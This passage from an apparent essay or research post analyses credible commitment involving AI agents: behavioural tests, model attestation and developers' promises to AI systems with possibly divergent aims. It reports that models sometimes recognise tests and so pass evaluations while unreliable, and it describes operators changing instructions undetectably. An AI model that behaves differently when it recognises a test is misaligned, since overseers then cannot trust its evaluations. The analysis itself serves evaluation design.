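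These models accepted worthless evidence, so they went further than Huck and Müller's followers, whose reports were right at least 90% of the time. A model that cooperates whenever it sees a high score would also cooperate with a cheat who could insert a false one. None of these experiments gave a model both a strong prior expectation and a noisy report that contradicted it, so they don't show how models would behave in Bagwell's game.

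### What others can know about a deployed agent

A person or company dealing with an AI agent today can rarely read its code or simulate it exactly. They can more realistically rely on tests of its behaviour and on attestations, which are signed statements from the computer or its operator about which model is running. The assessments below are inferences from the theoretical models above, not findings about particular products.

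| Evidence | Can a reliable agent look unreliable? | Can an unreliable agent look reliable? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behavioural tests | Yes, if the test is unlike real use | Yes, especially if the agent recognises the test |
| Attestation of the model | Only by being missing | Rarely about which model it is, but easily about what it will do |

Bagwell's theorem applies to tests of AI agents because the tests can err in both directions, but few people are as certain about AI agents as his follower is about the leader. Take Bagwell's payoffs, with S for an agent that keeps its agreements and C for one that doesn't. Suppose tests wrongly fail 2% of reliable agents and wrongly pass 30% of unreliable ones. An observer who believed before the test that between about 3% and 77% of agents were unreliable should act on the result. If the observer does, a developer gets 4.96 from a reliable agent and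 4.6 from an unreliable one, so it has a reason to build the reliable one.

That reason disappears once the two error rates add up to more than 50%. Developers and testing institutes have reported that models sometimes recognise tests, which raises the share of unreliable agents that pass. Running more tests may not help, because an agent that recognises one test will probably recognise others like it. If each test independently missed 30% of unreliable agents, only about one in 400 of those agents would pass five in a row, but an agent that recognises the tests could pass all five.

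Attestation can prove that an operator kept its promise about which model it runs, but not that it broke the promise. A false attestation is unlikely if the signing keys are secure, but an attestation may be missing because the operator secretly switched models, because the hardware doesn't support it, or because the connection failed. How strongly a missing attestation suggests a breach depends on how common the innocent explanations are. If 2% of operators run some other model and attestations from the rest fail 1% of the time, about two thirds of missing attestations come from operators who switched. Others are then right to treat a missing attestation as a breach, and operators who haven't switched have a clear reason to keep running the promised model.

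But the promise that matters is usually about what the agent will do. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment, changing the instructions changed how exploitative the same model's programs were. Kundu and colleagues note that two agents are exact copies only if they have the same model, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions. If an attestation covers only the model, the operator can change the instructions without anyone noticing. Duclaux and colleagues describe this kind of undetectable deviation, which leaves the operator no more able to commit than if nobody observed anything.

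The most favourable case is a system with a long public record and an attestation that covers its instructions and software too. Language models usually act partly at random, so the operator of such a system has in effect committed to a known mixture of actions. If the record shows that the system keeps its agreements 99% of the time, others can rely on that figure even if they can't see clearly what the system is doing in their own case. The same is true of a guard's published schedule. The record must come from real use or from tests that the system can't recognise as tests.

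Such a record loses much of its value when the developer replaces the model. But frequent replacement also renews the doubt that Cripps and colleagues found necessary for a lasting reputation, so observers continue to have reason to look at new evidence.

### Promises to AI systems

People may also want AI systems to believe them. Some AI safety researchers have proposed that developers make deals with AI systems whose aims may differ from the developers' own. A developer might promise such a system money to spend on its aims, or some other benefit, if it reveals those aims or works honestly. The developer is then the leader and the AI system the follower. Both of Schelling's conditions are hard to meet because the system usually has to act first, after which the developer could withhold the benefit, and the system can do little to check whether the promise is real.

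This reverses the roles in the story of Alice and Bobble. The AI system has to decide whether to trust the developer but can't simulate the developer, while the developer can run the system as often as it likes on invented offers to see how it replies. A genuine offer may have exactly the same text as an invented one. In that case the text gives the system no evidence about which kind it has received, so the system's reply depends entirely on what it already believes about such offers.

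Tests that use unpaid offers can lead a system to refuse a sincere developer's genuine offers, as a simple calculation (not taken from those proposals) shows. Suppose a system gains 1 if it accepts an offer and the developer pays, loses 2 if it accepts and the developer doesn't pay, and gets 0 if it refuses. It should accept only if it thinks the chance of payment is above two thirds. If nine offers in ten are tests in which nobody pays, the chance is at most 10%, and the system should refuse every offer, including the genuine ones. If the developer always honours genuine offers, it would also have to pay in about 63% of the tests to make acceptance worthwhile.

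Evidence from outside the conversation could help a model judge a developer's promise. The developer could publish the promise, hand the promised money to an independent trustee and report each payment. The trustee would make the promise harder to take back, and later models could learn about the payments from public documents in their training data. The developer chooses that data, though, and could leave out broken promises or add payments that never happened. Accounts from many independent sources would be harder to fake, but a model can't easily check that those sources exist.

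A developer that wants future models to believe its offers has a reason to avoid making false ones in tests now. But a false offer may be one of the few ways to find out what a model would do if it thought a deal was real.
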